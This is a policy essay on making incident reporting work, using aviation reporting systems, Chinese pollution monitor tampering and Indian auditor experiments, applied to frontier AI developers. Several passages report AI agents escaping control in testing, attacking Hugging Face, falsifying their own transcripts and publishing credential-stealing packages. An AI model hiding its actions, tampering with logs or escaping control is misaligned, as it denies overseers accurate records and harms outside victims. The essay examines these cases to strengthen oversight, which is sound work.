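In the earlier example, a duty-holder lost 100 (*R*) by reporting an incident and 300 (*H*) if a cover-up failed. The detection probability *p* was 0.2, so the expected loss from concealment was 60, and any protection that brings *R* below 60 makes reporting the better choice. How much a protection lowers *R* depends on where the loss comes from. Suppose 70 of the 100 is a legal penalty and 30 is damage from bad publicity.

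| Protection | Expected loss from reporting | Better than concealment? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | No |
| Confidentiality towards the public | 70 | No |
| Half the legal penalty | 65 | No |
| Bar on using the report as evidence | 44 | Yes |
| Immunity from the legal penalty | 30 | Yes |
| Confidentiality and a bar on use | 14 | Yes |

Even if the authority is barred from using the report, it can still punish the duty-holder by proving the case another way. If it succeeds one time in five, the expected loss is 0.2 × 70 + 30 = 44. But a report also helps investigators find other evidence. If it raises their chance of doing so to 0.6, the expected loss is 72 and concealment is again the better choice for the duty-holder. The bar therefore has to cover both the report and whatever the authority learns through it.

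### Why pilots write to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish aviation regulator, the accident led to the first reporting system in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the programme in April 1975. Within months it arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports.

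The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, fills in a form that includes a strip with the pilot's name. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement case. But NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached.

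The pilot needs the strip if the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else, such as a controller. The FAA may still make a finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these are true:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence
- no FAA enforcement case has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
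- the pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose the FAA would suspend a pilot's licence for 60 days over a mistake and has a one in five chance of hearing about it. A pilot who stays silent faces an average suspension of 12 days, and reporting the mistake reduces that to zero. The pilot therefore has a reason to report even though there is no separate penalty for staying silent, and that reason gets stronger as the FAA becomes more likely to find out.

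Pilots can't always tell whether they will qualify for the waiver of sanction. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction not as easy*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board accepted that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but refused to call it inadvertent. In *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, by contrast, the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed the board's decision on a pilot's claim to the waiver and cancelled a 60-day suspension. This uncertainty discourages reporting less than it might, because the FAA can't use the report, so a pilot who fails to get the waiver is no worse off than one who stayed silent.

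The chance that the protection fails would matter much more if the report went straight to the enforcers. In the example with a penalty of 100, a reporter who put that chance at 70 percent would expect to lose 70, and would do better to hide the incident.

One objection to immunity is that it lets careless people escape punishment. This does little harm in aviation, because a careless pilot may die in a crash and so has strong reasons to be careful anyway. The five-year condition also limits repeat use, since a finding of violation counts against the pilot even when the FAA waives the penalty. But if an AI developer's agents break into a hospital's servers, most of the harm falls on other people, so full immunity would remove much more of the developer's reason to be careful.

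The ASRS also excludes accidents. It is good evidence that people will report near misses if they are protected, but it provides little evidence about whether immunity would have persuaded Chinese mine owners to report deaths.

### Denmark before and after

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the Danish regulator to reveal the contents of aviation incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen. In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why its members were reluctant to report, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law.

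The new law made reporting both compulsory and safe. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopaedia, describes the law, drawing on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service. A controller or pilot who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence, or alcohol or drugs. Failing to report is punishable by a fine, and revealing a reporter's identity is an offence.

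Controllers and pilots often see the same event. If a controller lets two aircraft get too close, a pilot must report it and has nothing to fear from doing so. The controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. The law therefore lowered *R* and raised *p*, because each witness became likely to report to the authority.

Immunity did not remove every consequence. Investigators can tell management about a controller whose skills have declined, and Naviair can require retraining or take the controller off the job. It does this for safety, not as punishment, though a controller who loses a licence may still feel punished.

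Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation group that collected examples of such systems. This increase probably overstates how much more honest people became. The law had also made reporting compulsory, the regulator had issued a list of events to report, and Naviair had briefed its controllers at length. Reports of aircraft flying too close together are a fairer comparison, and they rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots already had a reporting form before 2001, and their reports increased by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

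These figures can't separate the effect of immunity from that of compulsory reporting. The fall after 1997 is better evidence on confidentiality, because the loss of secrecy seems to have been the main change. Dekker and Laursen write that reports increased hugely in every system that became confidential, but one of the two works they cite is Nørbjerg's account of Denmark.

### Too many small reports

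A system that protects reporters might also receive more trivial reports than its staff can handle. The ASRS received 91,970 reports in 2016, according to NASA (2017). In more than 41 years it had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued about 6,350 alerts, or roughly one for every 234 reports. However, most reports in a healthy reporting culture concern minor events, according to *Reporting culture* by Finland's transport agency, Traficom.

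Naviair evaluated every report, but its six investigators and recording specialists did full investigations, with radar recordings and interviews, only when aircraft had come too close. An AI regulator could set priorities in the same way. In 2017 the ASRS was receiving 378 reports per working day, so the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing would have been less than two hours' work for it. AI reports would take far longer to read, though, because an agent may take thousands of steps before anything goes wrong.

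Small reports can also reveal a pattern that no single one would show. The Danish regulator learned from reports that aircraft were entering runways without permission, mostly on leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. It ran a campaign in the autumn of 2002. Christensen reports 23 of these incidents in Danish private flying in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

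The jump to 52 may only mean that the campaign made pilots more aware of what to report. The later fall is more encouraging, since the regulator was still receiving thousands of reports a year, but private pilots might have lost interest in reporting this particular mistake. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a count of AI incidents doesn't measure risk unless one also knows how widely people use the systems and how often they report problems. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* also warns against treating ASRS reports as a valid statistical sample.

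A government that ranked AI developers by the number of incidents they reported would therefore mislead itself. It would also raise *R* for the most honest developer, much as the death ceilings did for an honest mayor.

### Protecting the report but not the act

A European Union directive made the Danish combination a common rule in 2003. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) later replaced the directive and has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Under Article 16, as reproduced in SKYbrary's *European Union Regulations*, member states must not start proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that come to their attention "only because they have been reported". An authority can still act if it learns about the infringement from radar data. Because the rule protects people only when the authority learns of an infringement through a report, it lets fewer careless people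 escape than full immunity would.

Article 16 also leaves national criminal law in place, which is a serious gap for someone worried about prison. Before the EU rules, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, complained that unwarranted prosecutions created a "don't get caught" culture in which few people reported anything (Moxon, Flight International). Legal protection may not be enough either. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed a very small sample of 13 European airline captains and concluded that the principle of fair treatment for honest mistakes had not yet had its full effect on reporting, though the captains generally liked the idea.

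Safety can also improve without better reporting. FlightGlobal reported that, since two fatal accidents in 2001 and 2002, European air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol blamed the poor reporting on a lack of legal protection in most member states.

Most aviation schemes protect careless people who report, but exclude the worst conduct. The British regulator promised not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that it knew of only through a report, except in cases of gross negligence. New Zealand's regulator protected reporters unless they had been reckless, but the country's aviation law still made carelessness an offence. The regulator thought this was why many people hesitated to report (GAIN Working Group E).

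The working group also describes the "substitution test" for deciding whether someone deserves blame. Investigators imagine a substitute with similar training and experience in the same situation, who knew only what the person knew at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blame is inappropriate. An engineer who trusted a faulty label on a network connection would pass this test, while one who disabled an alarm to finish work early would not.

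The test works less well for a whole company. There are so few frontier developers that all of them may run hacking tests in equally weak environments, and each could then say that any other would have done the same. A regulator would need a written standard for hacking tests before it could fairly call a company grossly negligent.

### Discounts for companies

The FAA offers companies a similar bargain. It forgoes civil penalties when a company finds a violation itself, discloses it and deals with it. According to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023), the FAA considers whether the violation seems inadvertent, whether the company acted immediately, and whether it then developed a comprehensive fix. Repeated violations get a further review and may lead to enforcement. For reports by employees under a related programme, the FAA stopped opening an enforcement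 file on each accepted case, a record people dislike having even if it brings no fine.

Under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive much of the penalty for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations, but it can still recover the money they saved by breaking the rules. This partly answers the objection that leniency encourages carelessness, because a company that skimps on a filter and then reports it can't count on keeping the savings.

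The legal scholar Jodi Short and the management scholar Michael Toffel studied this programme in two papers. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. So the discount seems to work best alongside a regulator that might find out anyway, as the arithmetic implies. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance, while regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. But these companies had volunteered, and may have been improving already.

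China's 2025 measures on cybersecurity incidents raise *H* by severely penalizing reporting failures that cause harm, and lower *R* by treating operators leniently if they took precautions and reported promptly. But an operator can't tell how lenient the regulator will be, so it has no definite figure for *R* to compare with the expected cost of concealment.

Because the discount depends on having taken precautions, a careless operator gets none and has the most reason to hide an incident. The regulator therefore learns least about the worst-run networks. It could instead give every prompt reporter the same discount and penalise missing precautions separately, as a breach of conduct responsibility. Careless operators would then have a reason to report too, as long as the two penalties together cost less than concealment.

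### Who should receive an AI report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicine and railways. Wei and Heim observe that few systems achieve two separate aims, learning from incidents and holding companies accountable. A company is unlikely to volunteer information to an agency that can fine it for what it reports, so a government that wants both may need two systems.

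In the industries studied, mandatory reports usually concern serious harm and go to a regulator. Agencies without power to punish mostly run voluntary systems, which reporters are more likely to trust. The cited researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. These reports are useful partly because near misses are so common. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents had caused no harm.

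An AI version of the ASRS would face obstacles. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar system, which NASA also runs. AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share information about their models, and have almost no unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other programmes. AI systems also cause problems in many industries at once. Wei and Heim worry that a close relationship between a regulator and developers could let developers capture the regulator.

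There is also evidence for accountability. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, probably because companies took more care when they knew an enforcer would hear about a breach. Confidential reporting would lose this effect, so it makes more sense for near misses than for incidents that hurt people.

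California's frontier AI law separates reporting from enforcement to a small extent. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general enforces the law. But the law has no equivalent of the rule that keeps Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) reports out of enforcement cases.

### What would protect a developer

For a mine owner, most of *R* was a penalty from the state, but an AI developer's losses are more likely to come from lawsuits. Suppose concealment costs a developer 60 and reporting costs 100: 10 in fines, 60 in lawsuits that rely on the report, and 30 in lost customers and extra scrutiny. If the regulator waives the whole fine, reporting still costs 90. If courts instead refuse to admit the report and anything learned from it, and plaintiffs can prove their case without it one time in five, the lawsuits cost 12 and the total cost of reporting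 falls to 52, which is less than the cost of concealment.

This is probably why 72 percent of physicians in a survey that Wei and Heim cite said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Without such protection, companies may also write less down, as McGregor suspects AI developers do.

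The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may make a company look less guilty, but it doesn't promise a lower fine or prevent a court from considering the facts in the report. Reports under the code go to the AI Office (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*), which also supervises the companies and enforces the rules.

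A safe harbour at the AI Office would have to go further. The European Commission could publish a fixed discount on fines for companies that report within the code's deadlines, preserve their logs and fix the problem, and deny it to those that knowingly ignored warnings. This promise would bind only the Commission, so California's attorney general could still sue over the same incident, as happened after the attack on Hugging Face.

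AI incident reports also raise a security problem that pilots' reports don't. A useful report on an agent may contain its memory, its messages and details of the systems it could reach. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that such reports could leak, or that attackers could target the reporting system. Keeping reports confidential would therefore protect other people as well as the developer.

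Victims have the strongest objection to protecting reports. If a company's report is secret and no court may use it, people whose medical records an AI agent has read may never receive compensation, or even learn what happened. The usual answer is to protect only the report, so that victims can still sue and ask a court for the underlying evidence, such as the developer's logs.

That answer assumes that victims know they have been harmed and that the logs still exist. EU law requires logs for some AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this period may end before anyone recognises a slow attack. A safe harbour could therefore require the developer to preserve the evidence and tell the people affected, but this would restore some of the disincentive to report.

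Suppose a developer owes its victims compensation of 50. It pays in full if it reports the incident, but if it conceals the incident, it pays only if the authority finds out. With a 20% chance of discovery and a penalty of 300 for concealment, concealment costs 0.2 × (300 + 50) = 70 on average, so the authority can still get a report by charging a penalty of less than 20 on top of the compensation. If the developer owes 100, concealment costs 80 on average, while reporting costs 100 even with complete immunity from penalties. In this example, immunity is not enough to make reporting cheaper once the compensation exceeds 75. Above that, the authority can get reports without reducing victims' compensation only by raising the penalty for concealment or its own chance of finding out.

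## Finding out without relying on the person responsible

If nobody will ever discover a hidden incident, a penalty won't give the duty-holder a reason to report it, however large it is. If reporting costs 100, the penalty for concealment has to exceed 200 when the probability of detection is 0.5, and 10,000 when it is 0.01, which most people couldn't pay.

Several weak ways of detecting accidents can work much better together. Suppose a sensor, an auditor and an employee would each independently reveal an accident one time in five. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is then about 49% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But if the same manager can switch off the sensor, replace the auditor and dismiss the employee, the three together may be no better than one. The rival officials in Liu's study of Chinese accident records were useful because the people hiding deaths had no control over them.

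### Automatic measurement

Chinese cities used to report their own air quality, and officials' evaluations partly depended on the results. In the mid-2010s, automatic stations began uploading the readings instead. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations. Reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles small enough to inhale) immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. Actual pollution can't have risen that much overnight, so officials had probably been reporting far too little of it.

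According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), pollution figures rose in more than 70 percent of the 123 cities after the switch to automated monitoring, and the rise was statistically significant in 33. If they had risen only because new instruments read higher than old ones, they should have risen everywhere. People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, which suggests that the earlier false figures had kept them from protecting themselves.

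Officials can still distort an automatic station's readings by interfering with the air it takes in. Four government employees in Xi'an, China, tampered with monitoring equipment 28 times in February and early March 2016, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). The head of one district's monitoring unit stuffed cotton into the samplers 12 times. Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reports that an official who had told subordinates to do "whatever it took" to lower the readings said in court that performance reviews had put him under "immense pressure".

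These sentences did not stop officials in Linfen, in Shanxi province. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* (2018) describes more than 100 acts of tampering at six stations between April 2017 and March 2018. The people who did the tampering were promised 3,000 yuan a month and given masks, hats and gloves to hide their identities.

By then the central government had already tried to take control of the stations away from city officials. In 2016 it hired six private firms to run nearly 1,500 of them. It paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities scattered across several provinces, so that no firm would get close to local officials. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the cities won the firms over by giving them other contracts. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its stations more than doubled,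 from a base of 12.5 percent. After these contracts, pollution readings at the stations fell, but satellite measurements did not. Officials also punished fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with such contracts, collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement.

The economist Lin Yang (2026), in *Discussion of Strategic Capture of Monitors*, raises a good objection. The satellite data average pollution over areas about 10 kilometres wide, so a city that moved its polluters a few kilometres away from a station, a form of risk displacement, would produce the same pattern without falsifying anything. A city might also hire the firm because it already works there, but convenience doesn't explain why the contracts increased only where the city's leader was young enough to be promoted. Staff of the private operator were among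 the 16 people detained in Linfen, which shows that such collusion did happen. But as Lin Yang points out, a city now had to give the firm a real contract in return for cheating, which local staff had once been able to do for free.

Officials can also hide pollution by not measuring it. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They also tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator therefore has to examine the gaps in a record as well as the readings.

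An AI developer's logs are automatic measurements too, but the agents themselves may tamper with them. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents falsified their own transcripts, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. A developer could send a copy of every log straight to storage that neither its agents nor its managers can alter. This would protect the record of what the agents did, though someone would still have to read it.

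### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution during three visits a year and report to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose the auditors and often paid them less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors presumably never took them.

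Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring.
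- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, with a known probability of 20 percent.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of the audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, much as Chinese provinces' death counts were just below their ceilings. The new system cut these false reports by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

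Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Because plants were assigned to the new system at random, this is much stronger evidence than comparisons between Chinese provinces. But we can't tell from the experiment which of the four parts mattered most. The regulator also often punished violations it could prove, and honest audits might achieve less where regulators don't.

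Repeating a small share of the readings can deter an auditor who cheats often. Suppose an auditor falsifies the results for ten plants, and each plant has a one in five chance of a second visit. The chance that at least one false result is exposed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. A single false report would have an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed.

Under the Illinois law on frontier AI, large developers will choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Paying auditors from a central fund might help, but the Chinese stations show that a company could still offer an auditor other work, so the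 rules would have to cover that too.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. Current audits reach the lowest level at best, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to move soon to the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from mandatory audits. However, they have little reason to exaggerate the limits of current audits.

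Auditing an AI developer is also harder than auditing a chimney's emissions, because the company may have changed its models before a second inspector can check the first one's findings. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and call for new reviews after serious incidents. Some checks would still be easy to repeat, such as testing whether a computer meant to be isolated can reach the internet.

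### A direct line to the capital

After the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, when local leaders were slow to share bad news, China built an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to Beijing. It started in April 2004 and cost the central and local governments 730 million yuan, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. By 2014, 98 percent of health facilities at county level and above were using it. Doctors could also report "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause), which let them report a new disease before it had a name.

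However, an expert committee normally had to approve reports of unexplained pneumonia. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* describes how the authorities temporarily let doctors report without this approval during an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in 2013. Doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. The outbreak had also made doctors more alert, so dropping the approval step was not the only reason for the increase. But laboratories and investigators couldn't keep up, so the authorities brought the approval step back.

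In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began treating patients with a strange pneumonia. According to a 2020 New York Times article in the NZ Herald, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept the cases out of the national reporting system. Local disease control offices had counted 25 cases by 30 December. That day two internal directives leaked online, and the head of the national disease control centre learned of the outbreak from social media. The first cases entered the reporting system on 3 January. Even then, a district official told a hospital doctor to wait for instructions from above before reporting, and the city counted only patients with a known link to one seafood market.

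In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026), the political scientist Dali Yang argues that the reporting technology was sound but the people using it still answered to local governments. Local disease control centres reported in practice to their own city's health commission, and hospitals had Party superiors too. A doctor could send a report to Beijing in minutes, but would still have to work for the people who had wanted it kept quiet.

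Better reporting would not have solved everything. Laboratories had found a SARS-like virus in December, and Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports that their results reached the disease control system but did not trigger a response that could have prepared the public. Dali Yang thinks officials and experts focused too much on the market and too little on possible spread between people.

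China has since revised its infectious disease law. The new version, in force since September 2025, generally puts new diseases of unknown cause in the most urgent class, which gives officials a legal basis to act before they know the cause. That law and a new one on public health emergencies also give some protection to people who report outbreaks. Provinces must take tips from the public through hotlines and the messaging app WeChat, and since February 2026 the first person to report a major outbreak can receive a reward. Nobody knows yet whether a doctor would use these channels against the wishes of a city's leaders.

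A direct line from AI developers to a regulator could fail in the same way. If engineers can report an agent's escape only after the company's lawyers agree that it meets the legal definition of an incident, the lawyers can block reports as Wuhan's officials could. Letting every engineer report directly would remove that obstacle, but the regulator would need enough staff to avoid the backlog that ended China's experiment in 2013.

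### What the press can add

Newspapers can expose an accident that everyone in the official chain wants to hide, but only if officials can't control what the papers print. All Chinese newspapers belong to the state, though Party officials manage some more closely than others. *News Content in Government-Controlled Media* (Chen, Egorov and colleagues, 2019, preliminary draft) compares coverage of coal accidents with at least 30 deaths between 2000 and 2018. After 2007, when new rules drew more attention to such accidents, papers run directly by the Party gave more coverage to local accidents at private mines than to those at mines owned by the central government. More independent papers covered both about equally. Before 2007, the two kinds of paper had covered these accidents similarly.

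Chen and colleagues suggest that when the government can't suppress news of an accident at its own mine, it draws readers' attention to accidents elsewhere. They started from official lists and an international disaster database, so their data don't cover accidents that nobody reported. A newspaper may print many stories about known accidents and never uncover a hidden one.

In Wuhan, Chinese journalists exposed many of the early failures before censors stopped them. The central government itself had learned of the outbreak from leaked documents, so suppressing such reporting also cut off one of its own sources of information.

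Even in Europe and America, where the press is freer, reporters need an employee to tell them about an incident inside an AI developer's own network.

### Employees who speak up

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. More than 90 percent were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent had their careers damaged, with the ranges allowing for cases where the facts are unknown. Four received death threats. At least 87 percent seem to have had moral reasons for speaking up.

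The sample consists of well-known cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded. Dramatic reprisals attract attention, so retaliation may be less common among whistleblowers overall than in this sample. Beri and Baker make a similar point about anonymity, which only 13 percent of their cases involved. But potential whistleblowers also hear mainly about the famous cases, and these may discourage them.

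Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation. By their last report, more than 80 percent had told someone outside it. Punishing internal reports may therefore only delay disclosure, but delay matters when an AI agent is loose on the internet. In Beri and Baker's cases, the typical wrongdoing lasted about three years.

One proposal is for an office that would receive and investigate tips about the whole AI industry. It would accept anonymous reports, advise people who are unsure whether to come forward, and help foreign employees get visas. It would also pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30 percent that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays. Financial motives played a part in only 27 percent of the cases studied, but rewards were rarely available.

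A whistleblower's reward depends on the size of the fine. If a developer paid California's maximum of $1 million for hiding an incident, the whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000, which may be much less than the value of their shares in the company. At the same percentages, the reward from a €600 million European fine would be €60 million to €180 million. Because the reward comes from a penalty, nobody would be paid for revealing a near miss that the company had no legal duty to report. For those cases, an office would have to offer a fixed payment or rely on people's consciences.

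### Outside researchers and victims

People outside a company can also find faults in its AI systems, but many don't know where to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had 7 questions and another had 53, and someone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models usually had to report it to each of them. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations. This makes reporting easier but doesn't oblige developers to act on the reports.

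Outside security researchers can't test a model that exists only on its developer's computers, but they may see what its agents leave behind on public services, as happened at the software registry RubyGems. According to the Institute for Law and AI, OpenAI's agents flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

Victims can discover an attack themselves, as Hugging Face did, but a small clinic with no security staff might never notice an intruder. A victim may also notice a break-in without knowing that an AI agent was responsible, or whose agent it was. A government could help by comparing victims' reports with those from developers. If a hospital reports an intrusion at a particular time, and a developer's logs show its agents connecting to the hospital's address at that time, the government can link the intrusion to those agents, which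 neither organisation could have done alone.

### The power to look

A government can compare records only if it can obtain them. The Institute for Law and AI points out that California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, but the law gives it no power to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Governor Newsom's September order asks agencies to recommend changes to the law, and the institute has proposed several.

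Its most important proposal is to make some events reportable whether or not they cause harm, such as a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, a model getting around its developer's controls, or the theft of unreleased weights. Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to stop them from avoiding reports by not looking for incidents, and preserve the evidence of an incident for five years. The Office of Emergency Services could compel them to hand over records and testify, direct them to investigate particular questions, examine their systems with outside experts, and publish its findings.

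These proposals depend on one another, because a power to demand records is useless unless the developer has made and kept them. A requirement for "reasonable" detection would therefore have to specify what to record, such as every network connection an agent makes. Otherwise, a duty to preserve evidence could give companies a reason to collect less of it. Keeping records for five years seems long enough for most cases, since only about one in twenty of the known cover-ups at Chinese mines lasted more than a year.

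Compelling disclosure is also slow, and it works only when investigators know what to ask for. California's attorney general could already issue subpoenas, but OpenAI answered them mainly with public material. An agency with its own technical experts could request a specific log from a specific night, which is harder to answer that way. The institute would also let the office confidentially warn other developers about a weakness they might share.

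### Who would notice an unreleased model

Suppose a developer is testing a model it never plans to sell. In one case, the model's agents break into another company. In the other, they take control of the developer's own computers but affect no outside systems.

| Who might find out | Agents attack another company | Agents take over the developer's own systems |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | Yes, if it has good security | There is no outside victim |
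| Outside researchers | Only from traces on public services | No |
| Reporters | If the victim or an employee talks | If an employee talks |
| Employees | If the company's monitoring works | If the company's monitoring works |
| Auditors | If they may examine internal use | If they may examine internal use |
| State investigators | Once they have a lead and the power to look | Once they have a lead and the power to look |

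The law may not require a report in either case. As the attack on Hugging Face showed, the EU's AI Act may not cover an internal model unless a released one was also involved. The Institute for Law and AI argues that once a released model triggers the duty to report, the report must also include any internal model that played a significant role. It suggests extending the duty to internal models that have a substantial effect in the EU.

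California's duty applies only to models above its computing threshold, and it isn't publicly known whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack passed it. The institute would therefore require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. It would also require the largest developers to report quarterly on the risks of using models internally.

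If the agents never leave the developer's network, the only people who can discover the incident without a tip are employees and auditors. Employees depend on the developer for their pay, and auditors depend on it for access and usually for their fee. A regulator could reduce this dependence by paying auditors from a common fund, giving them a copy of the logs that the developer can't change, and letting employees contact the regulator without going through the company.

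## Whom to name, and for which acts

Better monitoring, audits and tip lines make it more likely that someone discovers an AI agent's escape. A government still has to decide whom to hold responsible. It could name the developer's chief executive, its head of safety, the researcher who ran the test, the regulator who reviewed the company's safety plan, or the mayor who persuaded the company to build its data centre in the city.

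### Authority, knowledge and a duty others can check

A duty-holder needs authority over whatever the duty covers. If a head of safety can advise against a hacking test but can't stop it, penalizing them for unsafe tests will mostly lead them to write more memos advising against such tests.

The people named also need a way to know when the duty to report applies. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three break-ins that it had missed. According to Slabe, Anthropic attributed the unsealed test environments to "a misunderstanding". Nobody could have reported these break-ins promptly unless someone already had the job of reading the logs.

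Other people must also be able to tell whether the duty-holder complied. An inspector can't easily check whether a manager "developed AI responsibly", but can much more easily check whether the manager tested the network isolation before each hacking test and stored the result where nobody at the company could edit it.

| Candidate | Authority | Knowledge | A duty others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
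| Chief executive | Budgets, release dates, appointments | Mostly second-hand | Fund the monitoring and give someone the power to stop a test |
| Head of safety | Whatever the chief executive grants | Good, if the monitoring works | Run the prescribed checks |
| Researcher | Their own experiments | Often the first to know | Pass on any event on a fixed list |
| Regulator | Inspections and penalties, if the law allows them | Depends on reports | Answer every report by a deadline |
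| Local official who promotes the industry | Land, subsidies, perhaps local inspectors | Little | Pass on every warning by a deadline |

No candidate suits every duty. A researcher may see an escape before anyone else does, but about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and no single researcher chose what they did. Making researchers answer for the outcome, as Nie and Ji propose, could turn them into a moral crumple zone. A duty to report what they see is fairer, provided they can do so without the company's permission.

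Holding regulators responsible for how they handle reports, rather than for the incidents themselves, avoids giving them a reason to keep incidents quiet. British financial regulators already have a duty of this kind. They must decide within three months whether a firm may appoint someone to a senior post, and the government plans to shorten this to two. Anyone can check whether they meet the deadline. An AI regulator could be required to answer every incident report within five working days, although some officials would probably wait until the fifth day and send a reply with no substance.

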